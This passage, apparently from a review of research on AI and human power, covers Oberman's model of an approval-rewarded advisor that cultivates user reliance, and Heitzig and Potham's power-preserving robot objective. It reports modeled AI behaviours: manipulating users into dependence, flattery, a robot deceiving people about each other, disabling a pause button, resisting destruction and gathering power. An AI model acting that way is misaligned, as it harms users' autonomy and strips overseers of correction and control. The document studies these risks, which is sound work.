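Like the human in Harris and Suo's experiments, the two people also never change their behaviour in response to the assistant. A real bystander might complain, take another route or get an assistant of her own. If she learned to keep out of the hallway, she would avoid getting trapped but give up whatever she wanted on the other side. Two competing assistants might protect both people or leave both worse off. Yang and colleagues leave the study of adaptive people to future work.

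Outside grid worlds, assistants built for one user already affect other people. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants based on language models. The problems it describes include revealing one person's stored data to another, drawing sensitive conclusions about people who never used the assistant, and mistaking a third person's speech for the user's instructions. The review included only studies with an identifiable risk, so it can't show how common these problems are.

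Yang's measure is hard to apply to such cases. In a grid, a bystander has a few possible moves, and a computer can simulate the results of each. To apply it to a colleague who can no longer book a meeting room, someone would first have to decide which actions to count, how far ahead to look and which differences between outcomes matter.

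## Can an AI that only gives advice reduce its user's power?

An AI that only gives advice can reduce its user's power if the user habitually follows its advice. The assistants that Yang and her colleagues tested could push boxes and freeze people, whereas an advisor changes the world only when somebody acts on its advice. For this reason, some AI safety researchers have proposed "boxing" advanced systems, which means letting them only answer questions. But they worried from the start that a persuasive system could act through the people who read its answers.

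In August 2026, Adam Oberman of McGill University mathematically modeled how advice alone could reduce a user's power in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. He proves that relying more on an advisor never raises what a person can guarantee for themselves, provided the advisor has a wide enough range of messages. He also proves that an advisor rewarded by the user's approval will increase the user's reliance on it if it looks far enough ahead and approval rises with reliance.

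### How reliance grows

Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows them turn by turn.

Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. In each round, the probabilities of the next state are

(1 − ε) · T₀ + ε · D

T₀ gives the probabilities if the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives them if the person follows the latest message's recommendation. At ε = 0 the person ignores the advisor, and at ε = 1 the effect is the same as if the advisor acted directly.

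The messages also change ε itself:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. Engaging or flattering messages have a high η. Suppose ε is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The old reliance fades to 0.19 and the message adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so ε rises to 0.27. If the advisor keeps sending such messages, ε approaches η/(η + δ), or 2/3. If reliance never faded, ε would approach 1.

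A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was about to do. Checking each recommendation for harm would therefore miss it.

In this model, the person's reliance on the advisor changes by a fixed rule, not by the person's choice. The state includes the current level of reliance, so the advisor faces an ordinary MDP in which the person is part of the environment.

### Comparing power without averaging over goals

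Oberman counts one position as at least as powerful as another if a person could do at least as well from it for every possible goal. This comparison comes first because, unlike POWER, it doesn't depend on which goals we consider likely.

We can tell whether position X is at least as good as position Y for every goal by comparing the futures that the person could bring about from each. A future here means the share of time that the person spends in each state taking each action, with later times counting for less. If every future available from Y is also available from X, then X is at least as good as Y for every goal. Conversely, if some future is available only from Y, we can construct a goal that ranks it above everything available from X.

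The junction with doors to A, B and C offers at least as much power with all three doors open as with C locked. But the order is partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. It doesn't rank locking A against locking C, because someone who wants A is better off with C locked and someone who wants C is better off with A locked. Oberman's own example of an unranked pair is a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere.

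A numerical measure can break such ties, but only by adding an assumption. With independent uniform rewards, for example, POWER is 2/3 whichever door is locked, so the two positions are equal. Another distribution of goals could give either position more POWER. Any measure that never falls when new futures become available is consistent with the partial order, so a result about that order holds for all such measures. The partial order also avoids the problem Tarsney identified, which is that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

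Oberman also objects that POWER can be high because of luck rather than control. If rewards in some state are high whatever the person does there, POWER is high too, even though the person controls nothing.

### What can the person still guarantee?

Once ε is above 0, the futures a person can bring about depend partly on the advice. Oberman therefore measures the person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the advisor recommends. For a goal u, a state x and a level of reliance ε, this is

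W_u(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V_u

where π is the person's own plan, σ is the advisor's way of choosing messages, and V_u is the resulting value for the goal. The person's plan applies in the rounds when they don't follow the advice, and it can't make use of the messages. We hold ε fixed while we calculate this value.

This definition treats the advisor as hostile even if it isn't. Oberman connects it with the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does.

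He measures the advisor's power differently, by how far it can shift the probabilities of events from their defaults. In a single round, the advisor can't change any event's probability by more than ε, so if ε is 0.2, the limit is 20 percentage points. These shifts can add up over many rounds. Causing an accident counts as much as preventing one, because the measure doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad.

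The main theorem about the person's power assumes what Oberman calls the echo condition. This condition requires that, whatever the person might do, the advisor has some message, or random mix of messages, that recommends the same action and leads to the same results. Under this condition, for any goal, W_u never rises as ε rises.

In the proof, an advisor with more influence can imitate one with less. Suppose the person follows advice 20% of the time in one case and 50% of the time in another. At 50%, the advisor can send a harmful message 40% of the time and otherwise recommend what the person already planned to do. The harmful message then takes effect in 20% of rounds and the person's plan in the other 80%, the same as when the person follows harmful advice 20% of the time. The advisor can therefore do at least as much damage at 50% as at 20%.

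The result can fail without the echo condition. For example, if a navigation system could only send routes better than any the driver could find alone, relying on it more would raise what the driver can guarantee. Oberman considers the echo condition realistic for language models, since they can recommend almost anything.

The theorem doesn't imply that relying on good advice makes people worse off. An advisor that always recommends what the person was going to do doesn't harm them, but their guarantee can still fall as ε rises, because the advisor could start sending different messages. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment accounts for this by adding the person's lost guarantee to the harm from past steering, then subtracting a credit if the actual advice is better than the worst possible. The index is 0 for an advisor that only repeats the person's own plans.

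### How much can reliance cost?

If a goal pays between 0 and 1 per round, the guarantee falls short of what the person could achieve alone by at most

ε/(1 − γ)²

In each round, the advice diverts the person with probability at most ε. At worst, a single diversion makes them lose all the value they could have obtained from then on, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). Summing these possible losses over all rounds, with later rounds discounted, gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

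Suppose γ is 0.9 and the person follows the advice in one round out of twenty, so ε is 0.05. The most they could achieve is 10, and the bound allows a loss of 5. The actual loss depends on whether they can recover from bad advice. If bad advice affects only the round in which they follow it, they lose 0.5. If it can put them in a worthless state they can never leave, as in another of Oberman's examples, they lose about 3.1.

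The bound is useless for far-sighted people unless they rarely follow the advice. Once ε reaches 1 − γ, the bound no longer rules out the person losing all their power. At γ = 0.99, ε reaches that threshold when they follow the advice just 1% of the time.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

These results describe what an advisor could do with a person's reliance. To show why an advisor would try to increase it, Oberman assumes that its reward in each round is the user's approval. It chooses between two kinds of message:

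- An ordinary answer earns the most approval for its content and builds no reliance.
- A cultivating message is more engaging but slightly less useful. It earns c less approval and builds reliance at rate η.

Either way, the advisor also gets a bonus of αε, because users who already rely on it question its answers less and rate them higher.

Suppose reliance starts at 0 and doesn't fade. One cultivating message costs c now and raises ε by η, which adds αη to the approval in every later round. With discounting, those gains are worth αηγ/(1 − γ), so the message pays for itself when

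γ > c/(αη + c)

In Oberman's numerical example, α is 1, c is 0.1 and η is 0.01, so the threshold for γ is about 0.909. An advisor with γ below the threshold never cultivates, while one with γ above it cultivates from the start and later stops, because each message adds less as ε approaches 1.

Now let γ be 0.95 and suppose that reliance returns to 0 after every session. In a fifteen-round session, a cultivating message in the first round can raise approval in only the fourteen later rounds. The discounted gain is about 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message. With sixteen rounds, the gain is about 0.102. The best policy therefore includes cultivating messages in sixteen-round sessions but not in fifteen-round ones.

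The change in policy is abrupt, but at sixteen rounds it amounts to a single message. The same calculation gives the best policy for longer sessions:

| Rounds in a session | Cultivating messages | Reliance (ε) by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 64 | 0.47 |

With no limit on length and γ = 0.99, the advisor would send 229 cultivating messages and ε would reach 0.90.

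The person in the example repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard task. Both kinds of message recommend the easy one, so the person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. If the session has no limit and γ = 0.95, this guarantee falls from 1 to about 0.53.

The harm in this example comes partly from the assumption that the advisor can also recommend the hard task and earn just as much approval as it would for an ordinary answer. So the theorem explains why an advisor would build up reliance, but not why it would then use that reliance against the person.

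If reliance fades between messages, the best policy is harder to work out. Oberman proves only part of the answer and computes the rest for four sets of parameters. In one of them, the advisor never stops cultivating and ε settles at 2/3.

### A specific reward instead of most goals

Oberman assumes that the advisor's only reward is approval and adds a rule for how reliance grows, whereas Turner and colleagues compare many possible goals. He therefore can't conclude that most goals would lead an advisor to seek influence, but he doesn't need to assume which goals are likely.

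Unlike the symmetry theorems, his model includes a person who can lose power. He measures that person's losses by the one goal they had at the start and by the worst advice they might receive. His conclusion about incentives is only as plausible as his assumptions about approval, which we can compare with how people rate real systems.

### Do people approve of losing control?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

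In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received positive ratings more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, often because those users said they regretted it.

This gives some support to the idea that people can approve of a system while losing control to it, at least when they don't notice the loss. It also casts doubt on the numerical example, where approval keeps rising with reliance even as the person does less and less of what they value. We can't tell from the ratings whether reliance itself causes approval, because Sharma and colleagues didn't follow users across conversations.

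An AI may not lose any approval by building reliance. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes research in which people preferred overly agreeable chatbots, even though the chatbots left them more convinced that they were right and less empathetic. If c is 0 in Oberman's model, the threshold for γ is also 0, and cultivating reliance is the better choice whenever at least one more round remains. Limiting sessions to fifteen rounds would then make no difference.

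Instead of training directly on users' ratings, developers can use a preference model, a system that scores responses and supplies the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses to each. This didn't make disempowering responses much more common, although users seemed to prefer them, but it didn't make them much less common either.

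*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest real-world evidence on ε, from a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did about 60% of a control group who had talked about their hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the participants raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

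These percentages aren't estimates of ε, because someone who follows one piece of advice may still make most decisions alone. Some participants who followed advice may have intended to do the same thing anyway. Each participant had only one conversation, so the trial couldn't show whether following advice makes people more likely to follow it again.

### Plans, goals and skills

In Oberman's model, a person can follow the AI's advice or keep their existing plan, but can't use the advice to form a new one. For example, a driver can't infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and then choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can also learn from the messages can guarantee at least as much as the person in his model, so his bound may overstate that learner's loss. He leaves open whether the learner's guarantee, like that of the person in his model, never rises as ε rises.

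Reliance in the model doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, so people never learn to distrust an advisor that keeps misleading them. Oberman chose this assumption as a worst case. The model also keeps the person's goals fixed, so it doesn't cover an advisor that gradually persuades someone to prefer the easy task.

He also assumes that people's unaided skill does not decline. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model what happens when it declines too. In their model, skill improves with practice and decays when people delegate tasks to an AI, and people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them.

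If someone always delegates the same share p of tasks, their skill settles at

(1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

where 1 is perfect skill and Δ is how strongly skill decays. With Δ = 2, a person who delegates half their tasks ends up with a skill of 1/3.

When the share of tasks a person delegates responds to performance, almost every starting point leads either to perfect skill with no delegation or to no skill with total delegation. Suppose Δ is 2 and the AI's skill is 0.5. A person with the same skill who starts by delegating slightly less than a third of their tasks will eventually stop delegating, while one who starts slightly above a third will end up delegating everything. With a more capable AI, a wider range of starting points leads to total delegation.

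In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people delegate because the AI currently does the work better, so the advisor doesn't need to seek approval or influence. The model is meant to show what kinds of outcomes are possible, not to predict how quickly real people lose skills. But it suggests that giving up an advisor may not return people to where they started, whereas in Oberman's model setting ε back to 0 does, if the advice hasn't already changed their circumstances.

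Oberman proves that checking an advisor's influence only at deployment puts no useful limit on the loss. Oberman also proves that a permanent cap on ε limits how much of their guarantee people can lose, and that frequent enough memory resets remove the incentive to build reliance. However, neither caps nor resets undo the effects of past advice or restore lost skills.

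## Can an AI be designed to protect the power of many people?

Researchers have designed objectives that reward an AI system for protecting people's power and sharing it fairly, but have tested the most developed one with only one simulated person. Earlier work aimed more narrowly to stop the members of a team of artificial agents from depending too heavily on one another.

### Limiting what a partner could do to you

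Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure one agent's power over another by the damage it could do in a single step. Agent j's one-step adversarial power over agent i is the reward that i would lose if j did its worst to i for one step and then returned to its usual policy. In a game that lasts only one step, this is

rᵢ(π) − min_aⱼ rᵢ(aⱼ, π₋ⱼ)

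where π is the strategy profile and π₋ⱼ is everyone's strategy except j's. If all of j's actions cost i the same amount, j has no power over i, because its choice makes no difference.

Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. Li and Dennis illustrate this with the Attack-Defense game, in which one player's rewards are:

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other attacks |
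|---|---|---|---|
| Play X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Play Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A player can also attack, which always earns the attacker 0. When the other player isn't attacking, X earns 3 but gives the other player a power of 3. Y earns 2 and gives the other player no power. X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so Y is better when λ is greater than 1/3. The weight λ works like a probability here, since 3 − 3λ is also the average reward from X against a player who attacks with probability λ.

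Li and Dennis prove that every finite Markov game has an equilibrium in which each agent strikes the best balance between reward and power in every state, given the others' policies. Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that the payoff of a randomised strategy is the average of the payoffs of its actions. The penalty for power violates this assumption. In matching pennies, for example, a player can be exploited for always showing the same side but not for tossing the coin. The proof replaces the penalty with extra players, who occasionally take over one agent's partner and act against that agent. This produces an ordinary game, to which Nash's theorem applies.

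The penalty must apply in every state, including states the agents never expect to reach. If it applied only at the start, an agent would stop protecting itself once a partner betrayed it, because its model allows for only one betrayal.

Li and Dennis tested the idea in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two agents make soup. Each has its own distant pot, and both can reach a closer one. The fastest plan has one agent use the shared pot, where the other could spoil its soup with a wrong ingredient. With λ = 0.25, the agents mostly gave up that plan. They lost about 10% of their task reward, and each agent's power over the other fell by about 60%. In a variant where a wrong ingredient causes an explosion with a 100,000-point penalty, average power fell from over 100,000 to under 150, and the agents again lost about 10% of their reward.

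*Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) applies the same measure to teams whose members may receive misleading messages. In all of Li and Dennis's *Overcooked* experiments, the agents share one known reward, but an AI that protects people can't assume that it knows what they want.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that never tries to find out anyone's actual goal. For each person it has a list of possible goals, each of which is an event that the person might want to bring about. It estimates v(g), the probability that the person would attain goal g if they were pursuing it. The person's power W, in bits, is then

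X = Σ_g v(g)^ζ

W = log₂ X

X is an effective number of attainable goals. Someone who can choose any one of k goals and be certain of attaining it has X = k and therefore log₂ k bits of power, which is 1 bit for two goals and 2 bits for four. The logarithm also makes power add up across independent parts of a fully rational person's life.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that the robot prefers to give people reliable options. For example, a person might have a choice between two certain outcomes, or between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own. With the coin tosses, the person can attain any of four goals with probability 1/2. If ζ were 1, X would be 2 in both cases. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favour, X is 2 for the certain outcomes and 4 × (1/2)² = 1 for the coin tosses.

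POWER assumes that the agent follows the best policy for every goal, but people don't. In the robot's model, a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions, but not always the best one. The person's beliefs about what other people will do may be wrong. The modelled person also expects the robot to take the worst action that it hasn't ruled out by a commitment. Heitzig and Potham don't consider this expectation realistic, but they include it because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments.

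Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person who might want either has two buttons to press. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to doing A after one and B after the other, a fully rational person can get whichever task they want, so X = 2 and W = 1 bit. If the robot does A without waiting, the person can attain only one of the two goals, so W = 0 bits. If the robot plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't explain them, the person presses one at random and gets either goal with probability 1/2. Then X = 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 and W = −1 bit, so a robot that maximizes W will label the buttons.

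### Adding up power across people

The robot's reward in each state combines everyone's power:

U = −(Σ_h X_h^(−ξ))^η

where h runs over the people. The score is negative, and values closer to 0 are better. Because each person contributes through 1/X when ξ = 1, a gain matters most to the score when the person has little power.

For example, suppose a robot controls some doors, and Ann and Bob can each use two. The robot can leave the doors alone, or it can open more for Ann by a method that locks one of Bob's. With ξ = η = 1, the scores are:

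| Robot's action | Ann's power | Bob's power | Sum of power | Fairness-weighted score U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the doors alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | −1 |
| 16 doors for Ann, 1 for Bob | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 | −1.06 |
| 1,024 doors for Ann, 1 for Bob | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 | −1.001 |

A robot that adds up people's power would take Bob's door. The joint assistant in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds up people's empowerment in the same way. The fairness-weighted robot leaves the doors alone no matter how many Ann could have, because taking Bob's door would give it a penalty of 1 from his term alone. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice, which they compare to the idea of minimal individual rights.

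This protection weakens as more people stand to gain. Suppose Carol also has two doors, so that U starts at −1.5. Locking one of Bob's doors while giving Ann and Carol eight doors each raises U to −(1/8 + 1 + 1/8) = −1.25, so the robot now does it.

The robot maximises the expected discounted total of U over time. Setting η above 1 makes it prefer a steady level of power to a fluctuating one, so it has less reason to disempower people now to give them more power later.

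### Why the robot maximises only softly

The robot doesn't always take the action with the best score. If Q(s,a) is the expected long-term score from taking action a, which is always negative, the robot picks a with probability proportional to

(−Q(s,a))^(−β)

With β = 5, the robot takes an action 2⁵ = 32 times as often as one whose score is twice as negative. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because the robot needs to explore to improve its model of the world, and because their measure probably misses some subtle aspects of power, which full maximisation might push to terrible levels.

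All these formulas use powers and logarithms partly so that the robot's choices stay the same if a new source of uncertainty multiplies every person's chance of attaining every goal by the same factor.

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour. But the gridworld contained only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot shares power among several people.

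### A version derived from axioms

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, rebuilt the objective from explicit requirements. Some of these are standard in welfare economics, such as treating everyone alike and preferring a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one. Others are less common. A person whose power grows without limit must stop affecting the total, and some losses to one person must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to outweigh. Together with a few further requirements, these lead to the following formulas:

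| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Capability to attain goal g | C(s,g) = 1 if g holds in s; otherwise γ_h · E[C(s′,g)] |
| One person's power | I_h = log₂ Σ_g C(s,g)^ζ |
| Everyone's present power | P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h) |
| Long-term power | L = −log₂ E[(Σ_u γ_r^u · 2^(−η·P(s_u)))^ρ] |
| Robot's policy | probability of a proportional to (E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−β) |

C is 0 if the world ends without the goal holding. γ_h is the person's discount factor and γ_r is the robot's. The new parameter ρ controls how strongly the robot avoids uncertainty about long-term power. The robot can calculate L one step at a time only if ρ = 1.

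The requirements determine the form of I and P. They leave a family of possible formulas for C, and Heitzig and Potham took the simplest. They also allow several forms for L, and Heitzig and Potham chose the ones that make the robot avoid uneven and uncertain power. The requirements don't set the values of ζ, ξ, η, ρ and β, so people still have to make the ethical choices that these numbers represent.

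The 2026 paper shows how much hangs on ξ. Taking away one person's last binary choice can't be made up for by any gain to k others who also have 1 bit each, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1 this protects Bob against one other person, and at ξ = 2 against three. Giving everyone the same protection against the rest of the world's eight billion people would take a ξ of about 33. At that level the total depends almost entirely on the person with the least power, so the robot would sacrifice nearly any benefit to others for a small gain to that person. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

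### How would such a robot behave?

Using small models, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot is likely to make binding commitments, so that people can plan around it, and to ask for confirmation before obeying. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99, a robot concerned only with present power asks once. (Their 2025 calculation gave two requests because it left out part of the delay that confirmation causes.) Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people can attain more of their goals when others behave as they expect.

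One less welcome prediction is that the robot might deceive people about each other. Heitzig and Potham give an example like the game of Chicken, where each of two people can cooperate or defect. At either equilibrium, one person cooperates and attains their goal with probability 1/3, while the other defects and attains theirs with probability 1. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. The robot can get both to cooperate by making each believe that the other will defect, since cooperating is the best response to defection. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the robot's score is −10 if they know the truth and about −3.6 if it deceives them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects them to do.

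This design would also limit some choices for people's own good. For example, a person who can attain 100 goals might want access to a pill that causes a permanent coma. A robot with γ_r = 0.99 would provide the pill only if it estimated the chance of the person taking it at less than about one in a million per step. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power, but taking it would remove nearly all of that power.

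### Would it let people switch it off?

Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to let people pause it in most cases, but to prevent them from destroying it unless they are very unlikely to try. Being able to pause or destroy the robot is a form of power, so the robot has some reason to allow both. However, if the robot is helpful, people lose the power it gives them while it is paused, and lose that power permanently if they destroy it.

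In one of the paper's examples, a person has a power score of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and a working pause button adds 1 to either score. With γ_r = 0.99, the robot keeps the button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about 9% of the time. The robot disables the button more readily when people depend on it more. If the person's score without the robot were 50, the same formula would lower the threshold to about 1%. The proof describes these scores as bits, but its formula treats them as effective numbers of goals.

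Heitzig and Potham reply that such behaviour occurs only when it increases total human power as the objective measures it, so it isn't clearly undesirable. This reply is weak for the off switch. People want an off switch largely in case the robot's measure of power or its model of the world is wrong, and a robot that treats both as correct will give little weight to that possibility.

Heitzig and Potham propose a safeguard that deals with this more directly. Designers could make the robot assume a small chance at every step that it will stop working, or become corrupted and start minimising human power. This would discourage it from making people depend on it, and presumably give it a better reason to keep both buttons working. They haven't worked out how large the assumed chance would need to be.

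### How much power would the robot need?

A robot that protects people's power may gain a lot of power itself. Heitzig and Potham imagine a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot opens a box, hands over the switches that people can use, and goes on to the next. It keeps the others because handing them over would take time and wouldn't help anyone. It ends up with more switches than the people have, and it would flip its own switches if it had to in order to reach the next box.

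The 2026 paper calls it debatable whether the robot gaining power is a problem if human power rises too. The objective contains no term for the robot's own power, so a growing gap in power between the robot and people lowers the objective's value only if the robot's model predicts that the gap will hurt them. The people's safety therefore depends on the model being accurate and on the robot keeping the same objective.

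Soft maximisation increases the danger in one respect. Suppose some of the robot's switches would destroy the world. Because β is finite, the robot has a small chance of flipping one by mistake. It can foresee this and stop opening boxes when the risk outweighs the benefit. Lowering β makes it plan to stop earlier, but also makes it more likely to open another box by accident. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it would make many mistakes, then act with a higher β.

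### What if the model of people is wrong?

The robot's estimates of power are only as good as its model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham show this dependence in an example where the robot chooses how many options to offer. If β_h measures how reliably a person picks the option they want, the best number is about

(e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2 and β_h = 3, the robot offers 19 options. If its model of the person is accurate, they get the option they want about 53% of the time. If their real β_h is 2, they succeed only 29% of the time, and six options would have served them better. Heitzig and Potham's claim that their robot avoids overwhelming people depends on ζ. With a higher value, the robot would offer fewer options and the person would make fewer mistakes.

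They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to a kind of wishful thinking about how much power people have. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

The list of possible goals causes a similar problem. Suppose Ann's list has "have tea" as one goal, while Bob's has a separate goal for each of 16 kinds of tea. If both can have any tea they like, Ann scores 0 bits and Bob scores 4, so the robot may try to help Ann although the two are equally well off. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding such lists by making every state of the world a goal. But like empowerment, that would give credit for options that nobody cares about. In later work with Heitzig, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that this kind of power measure is a safe objective by itself, and note that a robot maximising it can exploit the choice of goals.

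### Whose power counts?

The formula for P assumes a list of the people whose power counts. Adding anyone to the list lowers P, unless that person is all-powerful. If Ann and Bob each have 1 bit, P is 0, and if Carol joins them with 1 bit of her own, P falls to about −0.58. A robot that updated its list as people were born and died could therefore raise P by reducing the population.

Keeping the list fixed removes that incentive, because someone who dies stays on it with little or no power. But then the designers must decide how to treat people who haven't been born yet. Heitzig and Potham expect large-scale use of the method to raise problems of population ethics and of deciding who counts as human, as in welfare economics, but they don't propose a solution.

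### When people want opposite things

Fair weighting can't give everyone more power when power is scarce. Suppose Ann and Bob share a room whose heating can be set to warm or cold, and the robot must commit to a rule for setting it. Each of them might want either setting. The table applies the 2025 formulas, with ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, to four possible rules, assuming that Ann and Bob are fully rational:

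| Rule | Ann's X | Bob's X | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann decides | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Always warm | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| A coin toss picks who decides | 1.125 | 1.125 | −1.78 |
| Warm unless both choose cold | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.6 |

When Ann decides, the robot treats her as equally likely to want either setting, so Bob has a probability of 1/2 of getting the setting he wants. His X is therefore 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. With ζ = 2, the robot prefers fixing the temperature to letting Ann choose it, because a certain outcome gives Bob a higher X than a gamble. With ζ close to 1, it prefers to let Ann choose.

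The rule with a default scores best and seems a reasonable compromise, but the scores assume that Ann's and Bob's wishes are independent. Under that assumption, when a coin toss picks who decides, each can expect to get their way three quarters of the time, because the other may happen to agree. If they always want opposite things, each gets their way only half the time. A robot that never learns people's actual goals can't distinguish these cases, so it will overestimate the power of people in conflict. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could gradually learn which goals are likely and give those more weight. That would make it more like an ordinary assistant, but it would have to rely on guesses about what people want.

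The robot can also divide resources unequally. Heitzig and Potham show that it splits money or materials equally between two people if each extra unit adds no more bits than the one before, but can give everything to one person if returns increase steeply enough. For example, if a share m of the resource gives a person m² bits, giving everything to one person scores higher (−1.5) than an equal split (−1.68). The rule that protects a person's last binary choice doesn't prevent this, because neither person has any power to begin with.

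Heitzig and Potham also leave out people's ability to reduce each other's power, and say that studying it will take both game theory and experiments. A robot that gives Ann new options may also give her new ways to threaten Bob. The robot's model can account for this only if it predicts how Ann will use those options and how Bob will respond.
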